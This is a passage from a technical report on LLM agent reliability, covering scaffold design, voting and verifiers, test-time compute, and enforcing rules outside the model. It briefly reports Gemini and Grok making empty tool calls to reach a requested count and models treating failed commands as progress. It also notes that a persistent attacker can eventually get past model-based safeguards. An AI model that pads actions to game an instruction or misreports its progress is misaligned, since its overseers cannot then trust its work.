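| without direct tool exposure | 0.00 | −0.14* | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, full scaffold** | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| without context management | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.17* |
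| without planning | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.18* |
| without direct tool exposure | −0.04* | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.15* |

Only seven of the 24 changes are clearly different from zero, and all seven are losses. Four of them are on the browser tasks, which had by far the longest runs. With the full scaffold, a typical browser run took about 100 turns for Qwen and 177 for GPT-OSS, compared with 10 and 18 for a calculation. This fits the claim that scaffolds matter most on long tasks. The experiment can't test the claim about frontier models, because neither Qwen nor GPT-OSS is a frontier model.

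### Keeping the right information in context

Context management had the largest effect. Without it, Qwen's browser score fell by 0.39, to about 0.05, because the accumulated history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. GPT-OSS, which started with a much lower score, hit the limit in 48 of 65 runs and lost nearly all of that score.

The size of these losses depends on the context limit. Wang and colleagues set it at about 65,000 tokens so that summarisation would be triggered. When they ran commercial and open-source scaffolds with the models' full context windows, summarisation occurred in only 2–5% of runs. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which tested four models on programming tasks, similarly found that context management mattered most when the window was small. It mostly let runs continue without changing how the models behaved.

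Keeping more history doesn't always help. The agent in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) operates a computer from screenshots, and its scaffold keeps the last three. On 93 tasks that involved several applications, the success rate fell by 6.6 percentage points when the scaffold kept only the latest screenshot and by 5.5 when it kept them all. The researchers ran each version once, so chance could account for much of either drop.

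Carelessly deleting an agent's history can be worse than not managing its context. *When the harness decides success* (2026) cites an experiment on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, in which naively dropping old history cut the success rate from 56.7% to 22.0%. Keeping the agent's plan in the context did not restore the success rate to its earlier level.

The scaffold can also lose information before it reaches the context. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the scaffold converts a tool's output to text, cuts it to a set length and later drops parts of it. Each step can lose something the model needs. Of seven agent frameworks in the paper's survey, two cut tool output in the same unsafe way, and the rest offered no consistent, safer alternative. Cutting off the end of a long reservation record, for example, could remove the cabin class, and the model might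 have no sign that anything was missing.

### Planning helps models that stop too early

Without the planning mechanism, GPT-OSS lost 0.18 on browser tasks, almost its entire score. It stopped too soon, with the median run falling from 176.5 turns to 63. Qwen's browser score did not change.

Planning did affect Qwen on the calculation tasks. Removing the plan doubled the number of runs that hit the one-hour time limit, from 22 to 44 out of 96, and runs without a valid answer rose from 24 to 47. The average score fell by only 0.02, partly because it was just 0.10 with the plan. For someone who needs an answer every time, the extra missing answers would matter more than the average score.

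*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that planning kept models working if they tended to stop early, and reduced repeated checking in models that tended to check their work for too long. Planning therefore seems to correct particular habits, and a developer has to watch a model work to find out whether it has them.

### Tools that suit the model

Scaffolds with many tools sometimes hide them behind a search function to save context space. In MH-Lab, the models usually found the right tool this way, but then called it by its own name instead of through the special command, so the scaffold rejected the call. Qwen did this in 95 of 96 calculation runs. It used three times as many tokens as it did when the tools weren't hidden, and got the same score. GPT-OSS also used about three times as many tokens on these tasks, and scored slightly lower.

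The same problem appeared in Hermes, a widely available scaffold. When Wang and colleagues turned off its tool search, Qwen's score on 12 browser tasks rose from 0.17 to 0.50. GPT-OSS went from using the browser in 3 of 24 runs to using it in all 24, but still completed none of the tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend letting a model call a tool directly once it has found it, as Claude Code does.

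A model that has to search for rules may miss them, just as it may miss tools. In *The Harness Is the Model*, qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of banking cases correctly in a scaffold with a reviewer, and was the most compliant of the four models there. When it could reach the bank's policy only by searching, it handled 82.1% correctly and was the least compliant. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the choice of scaffold made no detectable difference. The evidence that the scaffold's effect differs between models is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

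Training also makes models work better with some tools and instructions than with others. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT models edit code best through a particular patch command, while Grok 4.20 did better with separate tools for viewing and editing a file than with a combined tool. Line numbers helped most models read files but confused Grok. Telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls led them to check more and assume less, but Gemini and Grok often responded to the same instruction by making empty calls until they reached the number.

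### The gap between intention and execution

Gupta and colleagues see many of these problems as cases of an "intent-execution gap", a mismatch between what the model intends and what the scaffold does, or between what happened and what the scaffold reports to the model. For example, a model may intend to replace one occurrence of a function call, but the editing tool silently replaces every match. The model then continues working as if only one had changed. The scaffold may also shorten a long test log and remove the line that reports a failure, so the model has no reason to fix anything.

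Simple Strands Agent is a scaffold designed to narrow the gap. After each shell command, it returns the command, its status and exit code, the output and any error text to the model. If the output is too long, the scaffold removes the middle and keeps both ends, because test results and failure summaries often come last. An edit has to match exactly one place in the file. If it matches several, the scaffold rejects it and returns instructions for making it more specific. After a successful edit, it returns a list of the changed lines.

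Gupta and colleagues tested this scaffold on four programming benchmarks, adjusting it slightly for each model family. The scaffold matched or exceeded the published score in 61 of 66 cases. Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench-Pro, where the public test environments expose later versions of the code, which can inflate scores.

This supports the view that a poor scaffold wastes much of a model's ability. It supports elaborate scaffolds less strongly, since a simple one that reported events accurately recovered nearly all the published results. The test also covered all the rules together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

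The simplest scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' experiment gave models raw error messages as feedback and kept the whole history. The next one had clearer error messages, fewer tools, summaries of old steps and automatic retries. The logs show that models using this second scaffold explored less aimlessly and wrote smaller patches that broke fewer existing features. GPT-5.4 also used about half as many tokens.

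Even in this improved scaffold, models sometimes treated a failed command, or a test run that included no tests, as a sign of progress. The most complete scaffold checked each step, flagged such cases and could return to an earlier state. Judging by the logs, most of its additional gains probably came from this checking.

### Finishing the job and handing it in

A model can do the work and still fail because it never gives an answer. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five existing scaffolds, and on the calculation and retrieval tasks the scaffolds differed mainly in how often a run ended with an answer. On questions that every scaffold had answered, scores differed between scaffolds by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of ten combinations of model and task type. The share of runs with an answer differed by as much as 0.54. With Qwen, the ZeroClaw scaffold reached the time limit in 50 of 96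 calculation runs.

A submission check can recover some of these lost answers. ZeroClaw has an optional one that reminds the model if it has not saved an answer file. This check raised Qwen's retrieval score from 0.42 to 0.51, because Qwen had often found the right answer without saving it. The same kind of check in Hermes led GPT-OSS to save four more answers, but all four were wrong.

Rules about completion may matter even more for very small models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five scaffolds on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Mingbird, the one that controlled when a task counted as complete, came first at every size. But its results were unstable. With the smallest model, three rounds of testing in the same configuration averaged 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43.

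### Can a small model in a good scaffold beat a large one?

The boldest form of the argument is that a good scaffold lets a small model beat a much larger one. The binding constraint thesis does not support this, since it covers only models of similar capability. To test the claim, researchers have to run both models with and without the scaffold. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the scaffold would have helped the large model just as much.

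*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of small models with one larger model. In the team, an orchestrator plans the work and passes subtasks to three sub-agents, which search the web, run code and read files. A structured memory holds notes on each step, so the orchestrator doesn't have to reread the full history. The main comparison set a team with Qwen3-8B in every role against a single Qwen3-32B, which had the same kinds of tools but no sub-agents or structured memory. The orchestrator and Qwen3-32B both reasoned before acting.

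| Test (% correct) | 8B alone, with tools | 8B team | 32B alone, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step search) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The team beat the larger model on one test, tied with it on another and lost narrowly on the other three. These results are weaker than the claim in the conference abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that small systems "consistently outperform" much larger single models.

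The win on AIME was 33 problems out of 60 against 27. It probably came from the way the scaffold organised the model's own work, because removing the structured memory cut the score from 55.0% to 36.7%. With reasoning on, the orchestrator never called a sub-agent on these problems, so collaboration did not contribute.

On GAIA, Żywot and colleagues also tested the 32B model as orchestrator in the same scaffold. They report "only moderate gains" over the 8B orchestrator. When every component reasoned, the 32B orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, depending on the size of its sub-agents, while the all-8B team scored 24.8%. The two models were also only 1.2 points apart when working alone. GAIA has 165 questions, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that size made little difference on this test once a model had tools and could reason, but it doesn't show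 that teamwork made up for a lack of size.

*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) found no benefit from teamwork for the same small model. Qwen3-8B scored 23.6% on GAIA as a base model and between 17.0% and 21.8% in four multi-agent arrangements, although the 4B version gained 3.6 points from its best arrangement. Speed is the stronger practical argument for the small team. With reasoning on, it averaged 8.5 seconds per question, against 34.3 for the 32B model with tools.

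Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025), in *Humains-Junior*, similarly conclude from tests of a model with 3.8 billion parameters that "structured reasoning, not parameter count, drives reliability". In FACTS Grounding, the test they used, a model must answer questions using only a document it receives, and three other models judge the answers. Their scaffold is a prompt instructing the model to compare what it already knows with what the document establishes before it answers. On 500 questions, Humains-Junior scored 72.7% and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 73.5%.

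But GPT-4o did not have the scaffold in that comparison. When Yaron and colleagues gave it the same kind of prompt, it scored 85.3% on the first 100 questions, ten points above the 75.3% that Humains-Junior scored with the scaffold. The paper gives GPT-4o's score without the scaffold on those questions as 73.5% in one place and 78% in another, so the prompt added between 7 and 12 points.

The scaffold was not what made the small model competitive, at least not on its own. Humains-Junior is a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini that the company trained further on customer conversations in which assistants had used the same procedure. Yaron and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

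| | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| After further training | 55.0% | 72.7% |

The scaffold alone added 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and the training alone added nothing. Together they added 17.7 points. The training seems to have taught the model to follow the procedure, which the original model could not do reliably. GPT-4o-mini, another small model, dropped five points when it got the prompt without the training.

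FACTS Grounding also involves a single answer, with no tools to call or failures to recover from, so the binding constraint thesis does not cover it. The comparison does show that a company can train a small model to match an unassisted GPT-4o on this task, at about a nineteenth of the price on the same cloud service. A company that needs the highest accuracy would do better to give the larger model the same prompt.

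## What longer reasoning and repeated sampling can replace

An operator who can't get a better model can still use more inference-time compute with the same model, in four main ways. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The scaffold can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, which is called majority voting or, in many papers, "self-consistency". It can also collect several answers and keep one that passes a verifier, meaning a test, program or second model that judges outputs. Finally, it can check each step of the work before the next begins.

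In the airline case, the model might reason for longer about the fare rules. The scaffold might prompt the model five times on whether the customer can change the ticket and use the majority answer. A program might reject any booking whose flight number isn't in the timetable and prompt the model for another. Whether any of these methods can replace a better model depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes and how well the scaffold can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

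### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts err independently. A vote of five is right when at least three of the attempts are right:

$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{5-i}$$

Five votes lift 70% accuracy to 84%, but they lower 40% accuracy to 32%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours.

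| One attempt | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The gain is larger for an operator who needs every request to succeed. A model that gets each request right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of handling five identical requests without a mistake. If the scaffold takes a majority vote of five samples on each request, that chance rises to 41%. But on a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, voting makes the assistant more consistent and less accurate, because the assistant gives the same wrong answer more often.

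When a question has many possible answers, the wrong votes may split. If the earlier model with 40% accuracy never gives the same wrong answer twice, two right votes out of five are enough to win, and accuracy rises to at least 66%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses this reasoning to explain how voting can help a model that is usually wrong. It cites an early success with Google's PaLM-540B, whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. Such gains tend to shrink as models get better at answering on the first attempt, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025).

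### When attempts share their mistakes

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent. A model that misreads a fare rule once will probably misread it again. If ρ is the average correlation between two attempts in whether they are right, the share of right votes among N attempts has a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr),$$

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. With independent attempts, the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. Comparing the two gives the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

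$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

When the correlation between attempts (ρ) is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many attempts are made. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

This formula describes how much the vote fluctuates, which isn't enough to predict its accuracy. That also depends on which questions the mistakes fall on. Consider three models that all average 70% on questions with two possible answers:

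- A model that is right 70% of the time on every question reaches 84% with five votes.
- A model that always gets seven questions in ten right and always gets the other three wrong stays at 70%.
- A model that always gets half the questions right, and is right 40% of the time on the other half, falls to 66%.

*Odds Law* proves that as the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of questions on which an attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. The model that scores 66% with five votes would fall to 50% with unlimited votes.

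Measurements suggest that voting often makes a right answer less likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on a benchmark of hard science problems. For small models from two families, the vote reduced the chance of a right answer on most problems. The researchers confirmed the rate on 151 problems they had set aside in advance. They also tried two ways of using a few samples to judge which problems were worth a vote, but neither prevented the losses. A loss on most problems doesn't have to lower the average score, since the gains on the others may be larger, but it does make voting a riskier default than many developers assume.

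Some models' answers hardly vary between runs. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) examined models that vote on people's behalf. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Running the models five times therefore served the worst-represented group no better than running them once.

### Different models, similar errors

One possible remedy is to poll different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as evidence that the group "knows" the answers. That interpretation is generous, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people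 guessing at random would be right about 99% of the time.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

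Choosing stronger models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning also left far fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome, which limited the practical loss. Althoubi then tried giving more weight to confident answers, but this did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset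 and model. One measure of confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, predicted right answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on.

Another way to try to reduce shared errors is to prompt each voting attempt with a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the goal. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a test of this in a mathematics competition, where all the attempts had to run on one chip within five hours. The varied prompts did not solve the problem, and the paper concludes that the model's own accuracy mattered most.

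Some systems stop a model partway through a single chain of reasoning once its provisional answer has stayed the same for a while. This saves computation, but the repeated answers don't independently confirm each other because they all come from the same chain. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) searched a family of such stopping rules and found that better tuning did not fix this weakness.

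### A million steps without an error

Where mistakes are scattered, voting can remove nearly all of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Leading models of the time, working alone, could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks and almost never with more.

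MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passes these to the next call. The prompt omits the rest of the history, so earlier errors don't build up in the context and make further errors more likely.

For each move, the scaffold keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

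$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long requires only a few more votes per step. By this formula, a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle without error requires the following:

| Accuracy per step | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
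|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 70% | 20 | 50 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning stage, which made roughly one mistake per thousand moves. A lead of three votes on each move was enough, which required over three million calls. More advanced reasoning models were not much more accurate on single moves and would have cost thousands of dollars more.

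Before counting votes, the scaffold also discarded any response that had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, since they tended to come from confused reasoning. These long responses were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but they clustered on particular steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. Without the filters, this happened much more often. The filters reduced the number, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

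### Why the steps must be small

The method depends on splitting the task into small steps. If a model is 99% accurate per move, a single call that covers 1,000 moves will get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. Two calls would hardly ever agree on the whole sequence, so the vote would rarely have matching answers to count. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

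The answers must also be easy to compare. MAKER counts two votes as the same only if they match exactly, which works for a move such as "disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2" but wouldn't work for an essay. Because the right move at every position is known, the researchers could measure the model's error rate on a sample of steps, then choose the model and the required vote lead before paying for the full run. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model didn't fail on any step in both runs.

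The Towers of Hanoi is easier to handle this way than most real tasks, because a short program can solve it and the prompts gave the model the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues accept that they tested only whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it had the insight to make one. They have begun testing a version in which models split up the task themselves, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers. But they leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps.

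An airline's scaffold could vote on sampled answers for the cabin class or flight number, because these are short answers that either match or don't. It would have to vote before running the booking call, since a later vote can't undo a charge or an email. The wording of a reply to an upset customer is harder to vote on, because no two replies would be the same.

### Choosing answers with a verifier

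A verifier can help even when the right answer is in the minority. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

If a model is right 30% of the time and a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 81%. More samples don't change this share. With ten samples, the scaffold has a 99% chance of finding an answer that the verifier accepts, but that answer still has a 19% chance of being wrong. Halving the false acceptance rate raises the share to 90%.

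| Model's accuracy | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| 30% | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 70% | 96% | 98% | 99.6% |

A weaker model therefore needs a stricter verifier, unless the verifier already rejects every wrong answer, as a proof checker does in mathematics. With such a verifier, a developer can keep sampling as long as the budget lasts, and every accepted answer will be right.

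The constant 81% depends on every task being equally hard. Suppose instead that the model is right 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, so it still averages 30%. With one attempt per task, 81% of accepted answers are right. With five attempts, the figure falls to 66%, and with unlimited attempts to 47%. On the tasks the model can't do, extra attempts only give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer.

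Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They used the basic tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of tests for each benchmark as the standard of correctness. For most models, they generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. One program that passed the basic tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The basic tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't catch this.

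Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the basic tests but fail the thorough ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples, because even their programs that passed the basic tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that when a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. If the harm is large enough, the best number is zero, and the operator shouldn't use the model for the task.

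Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help. But developers often have no human-written tests and must generate tests instead. Stroebl and colleagues didn't study generated tests, but they expect these could make the problem worse by also rejecting correct programs.

### Trading parameters for computation

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of how far extra computation can replace model size in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is reasoning from it.

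The researchers tried two approaches, each of which required special training. In one, the model revised its own answer several times. In the other, a verifier scored each step of a solution, and a search procedure used the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. To train the verifier, the researchers had the model finish a problem many times from a given step and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They had first tried an existing set of human labels, but simply choosing the highest-scoring of many samples was enough to exploit the resulting verifier's mistakes.

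The best method depended on how hard the question was. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy questions, using all the computation for revisions worked best. Hard ones often called for a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty beat simply picking the best sample, while using up to four times less computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. But this comparison leaves out the computation needed to find out how hard each question is.

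Next they compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, which gave a single answer to each question. Both sides had the same total budget for training and use. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. A model with M times the parameters therefore costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If a developer trains the small model and spends the savings on inference, the small model can use

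$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times as much computation on each answer. Here R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. With M = 14, a model that will see little use (R = 0.16) can spend about 258 times as much on each answer. At R = 0.79 it can spend 63 times as much, and at R = 22 only 16 times.

The small model generally performed better on easy and medium questions, and also did well on some harder ones when R was low. On hard questions, or when R was high, the larger model was usually the better use of computation. On the very hardest questions, extra computation barely helped. Snell and colleagues concluded that computation in training and computation in use are not interchangeable one for one.

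A company that rents models does not face this choice directly, since someone else has already paid for the training and only the cost of use matters to the company. As R grows very large, the multiplier approaches M, so the small model gets 14 attempts for the price of one by the large model, if prices follow size. That is the least favourable case for the small model. The experiment also gave the large model no search or revisions, so it can't show that extra computation helps a small model more than a large one.

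Later work found larger gains. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a 500-question mathematics test after researchers tuned how it used extra computation. A model with 7 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two leading reasoning models of the time, on this test and on a harder competition. The best settings depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the question's difficulty, so a developer can't simply copy them to another task.

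Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) confirmed this dependence on a larger scale in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. They generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models, from 7 to 235 billion parameters, on four sets of reasoning problems. No strategy was best everywhere, and the right one depended on how the quality of a model's reasoning changed with its length. For a given type of model, more computation kept improving results as long as the strategy suited the budget.

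These results come mostly from mathematics, where answers are short and a verifier has a fair chance of spotting errors. They also measure what a model can get right, and provide little evidence of whether it does so every time.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A longer chain of reasoning usually helps, as it did in the word-adding experiments. But Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which it lowers accuracy (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant statements about probability, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always two.

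The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for more or less of it. In the natural version, they let the model decide, drew five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with long reasoning in both versions. When the distractors were pieces of code, asking for more reasoning lowered its accuracy to about 80%. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest.

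The drop for DeepSeek R1 appeared only in the natural version, so its long responses may have been a symptom of confusion rather than its cause, much as they were in MAKER. For Claude Opus 4, asking for more reasoning was enough to lower accuracy, so length itself probably did some of the harm. In their written reasoning, models identify the simple answer and then return to the distractions, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

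Familiar wording can have a similar effect. Gema and colleagues told models that a room of people had a 50.7% chance of including two who share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often treated the question as the famous birthday problem and began a complicated calculation. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractions made the birthday problem harder to recognise.

In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few examples of real students and their grades to the context largely corrected this.

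On logic puzzles, results were mixed when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. When the amount was left to the models, their longer responses were less accurate. In these responses, the models often tested every possible arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. The findings don't show that longer reasoning is harmful in general, but the highest reasoning setting may not be the most reliable. Customer messages and retrieved documents often contain irrelevant detail, so it makes sense for an operator to test an assistant at several settings on the work it will do.

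Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned, as the tests of obscure knowledge showed. Repeated sampling produces more guesses, and a vote picks the most common one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better individual models or "grounding", which means giving the model the relevant text. For the airline assistant, looking up the cabin class once is more useful than taking any number of votes on it.

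### The falling price of an answer

All these methods multiply the computation per task, so their use depends on price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, cost about 30 cents per question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

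At that rate, five attempts would cost what one does now in about seven and a half months. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the task, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

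Buyers may not see these savings in their bills. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year, and the price of a given level of quality by about half. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because the extra tokens used by reasoning models outweighed the drop in price per token. Zhu's estimates probably differ so much from Roodman and Bye's because they measure different things. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches last year's score will save a great deal, while one who moves to newer models that reason at length may save nothing. Zhu's quality-adjusted figure is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data changes the annual decline of 0.73 log points by 0.49.

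Cheaper computation also doesn't reduce the cost of mistakes. The model that is right 30% of the time, paired with a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers, needs an average of 2.7 attempts for each accepted answer. Those attempts may soon cost almost nothing, but 19 of every 100 accepted answers will still be wrong. If each wrong answer is a wrongly changed booking, the airline will pay as much to correct it as it does today.

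## The case that reliability must be enforced from outside the model

Better models, better scaffolds and more computation can all make an assistant break rules less often. But some safety engineers and AI researchers argue that a lower rate is not enough for certain duties. They say that if a rule has to hold every time, code or people outside the model must enforce it.

Suppose a model follows the basic economy rule 99.9% of the time, and the airline receives 5,000 requests a month to change basic economy tickets. The assistant will make about five forbidden changes a month. A model with a tenth of the error rate will still make one every two months. If the booking software checks the cabin class and rejects these changes, none will go through with either model, as long as the check is correct and every change has to pass through it.

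The difference matters more when someone is trying to break the rule. If a model resists 99% of manipulation attempts, and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* with safeguards that use a second model to screen an assistant's actions. These safeguards catch more attacks, but a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

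### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

The argument is older than language models. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) disputes the common assumption that a system is safe if its parts are reliable. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the onboard software treated these as a touchdown and shut down the engines. Such signals were normal for those legs, and the software met its specification. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the spacecraft, because the fault was in how the two interacted.

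Leveson uses the usual engineering definition of reliability and defines safety separately, as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can produce chemicals reliably while leaking toxins, and a machine that shuts down harmlessly whenever something goes wrong may be safe but unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability for assistants more broadly, to include how limited the harm is when an assistant fails, so their definition covers both properties.

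The case for outside enforcement is mostly about constraints, which limit how a system may pursue its mission. A chemical plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and avoiding pollution is a constraint. An airline assistant's mission is to help customers with their bookings, and getting an explicit yes before each change is a constraint. A gate outside the model can stop the assistant from making a forbidden booking, but it can't find the customer a good flight.

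Constraints can also conflict. Train doors must stay closed unless the train is at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. Someone has to resolve such conflicts before a programmer can write the gate.

### What the model cannot see

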